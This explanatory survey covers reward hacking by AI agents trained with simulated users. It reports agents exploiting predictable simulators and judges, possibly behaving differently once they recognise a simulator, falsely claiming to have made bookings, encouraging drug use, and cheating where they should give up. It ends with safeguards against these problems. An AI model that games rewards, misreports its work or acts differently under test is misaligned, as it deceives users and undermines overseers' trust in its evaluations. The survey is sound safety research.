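The paper prints the trained agent's version as $(1-x)(1-y) > -1$, which is true of all 25 pairs. The agent still gave the right answer, 9/25, and got full marks because the judge compared only the final answer. Nothing suggests that training encouraged the false step, but this reward doesn't penalize a tutor for teaching a student something false on the way to a correct answer.

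### Fitting one predictable simulator

*LOGIGEN* (2026) includes a controlled experiment on what it calls "user-simulator hacking". The main project generates customer-service tasks and checks the final database to see whether the agent completed them. For this experiment, the researchers trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. They set the simulator's temperature to 0.1 for one copy, which made the user's messages nearly predictable, and to 1.0 for the other.

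The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards and learned faster. When GPT-4.1 played the user instead, that agent's score on shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high. With GPT-4.1, the score of the agent trained at the higher temperature held steady or rose, and it eventually passed the other agent's score.

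The researchers suggest that the first agent had learned phrases that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. This is plausible, but they give no examples of such phrases. The agent may instead have become used to one way of writing, which would be poor generalisation. Whatever the cause, the experiment is a good reason to use scores with an unfamiliar simulator to decide when to stop a run, because the training reward did not reflect the decline.

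With the higher temperature, *LOGIGEN*'s full method raised a 32-billion-parameter agent's score on τ²-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%. But the test user was again DeepSeek-V3.2, so this result doesn't show how well the agent would do with other users.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) documents exploits in more detail, but the model in training was a simulator of human conversation, not an assistant. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters judged its replies. The simulator learned to write very long messages, repeat recent turns word for word, ask unnecessary clarifying questions, and offer several possible replies in brackets. When the researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, the simulator found new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been a judge in training. Rewarding an agent for asking questions carries a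 similar risk, since an LLM judge may not distinguish a useful question from a pointless one.

### Recognising a simulated user

An agent could in principle learn to behave differently with simulated users than with people. It would need to be able to tell them apart, which most simulators still make possible. In tests by Naous and colleagues, a detector easily spotted models prompted to simulate users. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) also reports very low realism scores for prompted models such as GPT-4o-mini, though some fine-tuned models with under a billion parameters did well.

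Human judges can mistake newer simulators for real users. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators compared a real and a simulated conversation for each of 500 sessions and picked the one they thought had a human user. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, four annotators made 312 similar choices. *MIMESIS* used a language model as the judge and reported how far the judge's accuracy was from 50%. The table is based on the assumption that this judge did better than chance.

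| Simulator | Judge | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant models, *TRACER* | People | Over 98% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages only, *TRACER* | People | 61.8% |
| Complete method, *TRACER* | People | 49.5% |
| Simulated programmers, *SWE-Together* | People | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5, *MIMESIS* | Language model | 92.3% |
| The 9-billion-parameter simulator, *MIMESIS* | Language model | 88.7% |

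The studies used different simulators and conversations, so they don't prove that language models detect simulated users better than people do. Still, they make it risky to assume that an agent can't recognise a simulator just because human annotators can't. However, these judges were asked to look for a simulated user, and the human judges could compare the simulated conversation with a real one. An agent in training has neither advantage, although it may have thousands of conversations with the same simulator.

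None of these studies tested whether an agent behaves differently once it recognises a simulator. An agent trained only with simulated users has no incentive to treat people differently, and its behaviour with people depends on how its habits generalise. The incentive appears when developers combine simulated conversations with human ratings and the two reward different things. The favourite-colour experiment suggests that an agent could then learn to use any reliable difference between simulated and human users, without explicitly thinking that a user is artificial.

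*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a 2026 forum post, proposes another way that agents could learn to exploit simulated users. Companies buy training environments from many suppliers, whose simulated users may disagree about when an agent should ask for help, push back or admit defeat. An agent can then earn the most reward by recognising each environment and doing what that environment rewards. If it can't recognise the environment, it can ignore the user and keep working, since finishing the task usually earns a reward. In environments with no simulated user, admitting defeat never earns a reward. The post suggests that this may explain why some agents cheat when they should give up, but acknowledges having no direct evidence about the simulators that companies use.

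### What developers have reported

Developers have published little about the simulated users in their training, so most public evidence about their models concerns tests and oversight in general. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how it is being trained, tested or monitored "metagaming". Its researchers caution that models sometimes use "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably, and that a model can reason this way while being wrong about how the feedback works. A model that writes "this is probably a test" may therefore not have distinguished a simulated user from a real one.

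OpenAI's researchers also found that successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments they examined, according to a passage quoted in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a post critical of their report. The researchers consider metagaming harmless in itself but worth studying because a model would need it to get around monitoring. Their findings are evidence that models reason about being tested, but only weak evidence that models treat simulated users differently from real ones.

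A better test would change the agent's belief and keep the conversation the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, from OpenAI and Apollo Research) uses this approach to measure whether a model is seeking reward. Researchers could adapt it by training one copy of an agent to believe that a certain style of message comes from simulators and another to believe that it comes from people. If the copies then treated the same message differently, the belief would be the likely cause.

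### Catching exploits before deployment

Simulation lets researchers discover harmful behaviour before it reaches real people. This is a good defence of experiments like Williams and colleagues', which found agents lying about bookings and encouraging drug use. But researchers will find such behaviour only if the simulated population includes the vulnerable users and somebody examines their conversations. If the agent behaves harmfully with 2% of users, a random sample of 20 conversations has a 33% chance of including a harmful one, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. Searching the highest-rated conversations would probably find harmful ones sooner.

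It is also safer to use vulnerable simulated users to test the agent than to train the agent on their ratings. The harmful behaviour in the experiment came from the training and was not already present in the original model.

Separate judges, like those Suh and colleagues used on WildBench, are a sensible basic precaution because they prevent an agent from scoring well on a test by exploiting the quirks of its training judges. A judge that also influences training is less secure, as the booking agent's change of tactics shows. Checking the database is more reliable than asking a model, but a booking that can't be made leaves the database unchanged whether the agent admits the failure or lies about it. Both replies would earn zero from a reward for completed bookings, so developers also have to reward honest reports of failure.

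Varying the simulator helps with faults specific to one model, and raising the temperature is a simple first step. *LOGIGEN* also recommends using different models and personalities, and including imperfect behaviour. Variety helps less when the agent can identify which user it is talking to. In the population where 2% of users were gameable, the users were varied, but the agent learned a separate approach for the gameable ones.

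Human checks can reveal faults that every simulator and judge shares, but asking users whether they are satisfied isn't enough. A customer will be pleased to hear that a flight is booked, even if the agent never booked it. Reviewers need to see the tool results and, where possible, the eventual outcome. Their judgments should be kept out of the reward so that the agent doesn't learn to please them too.
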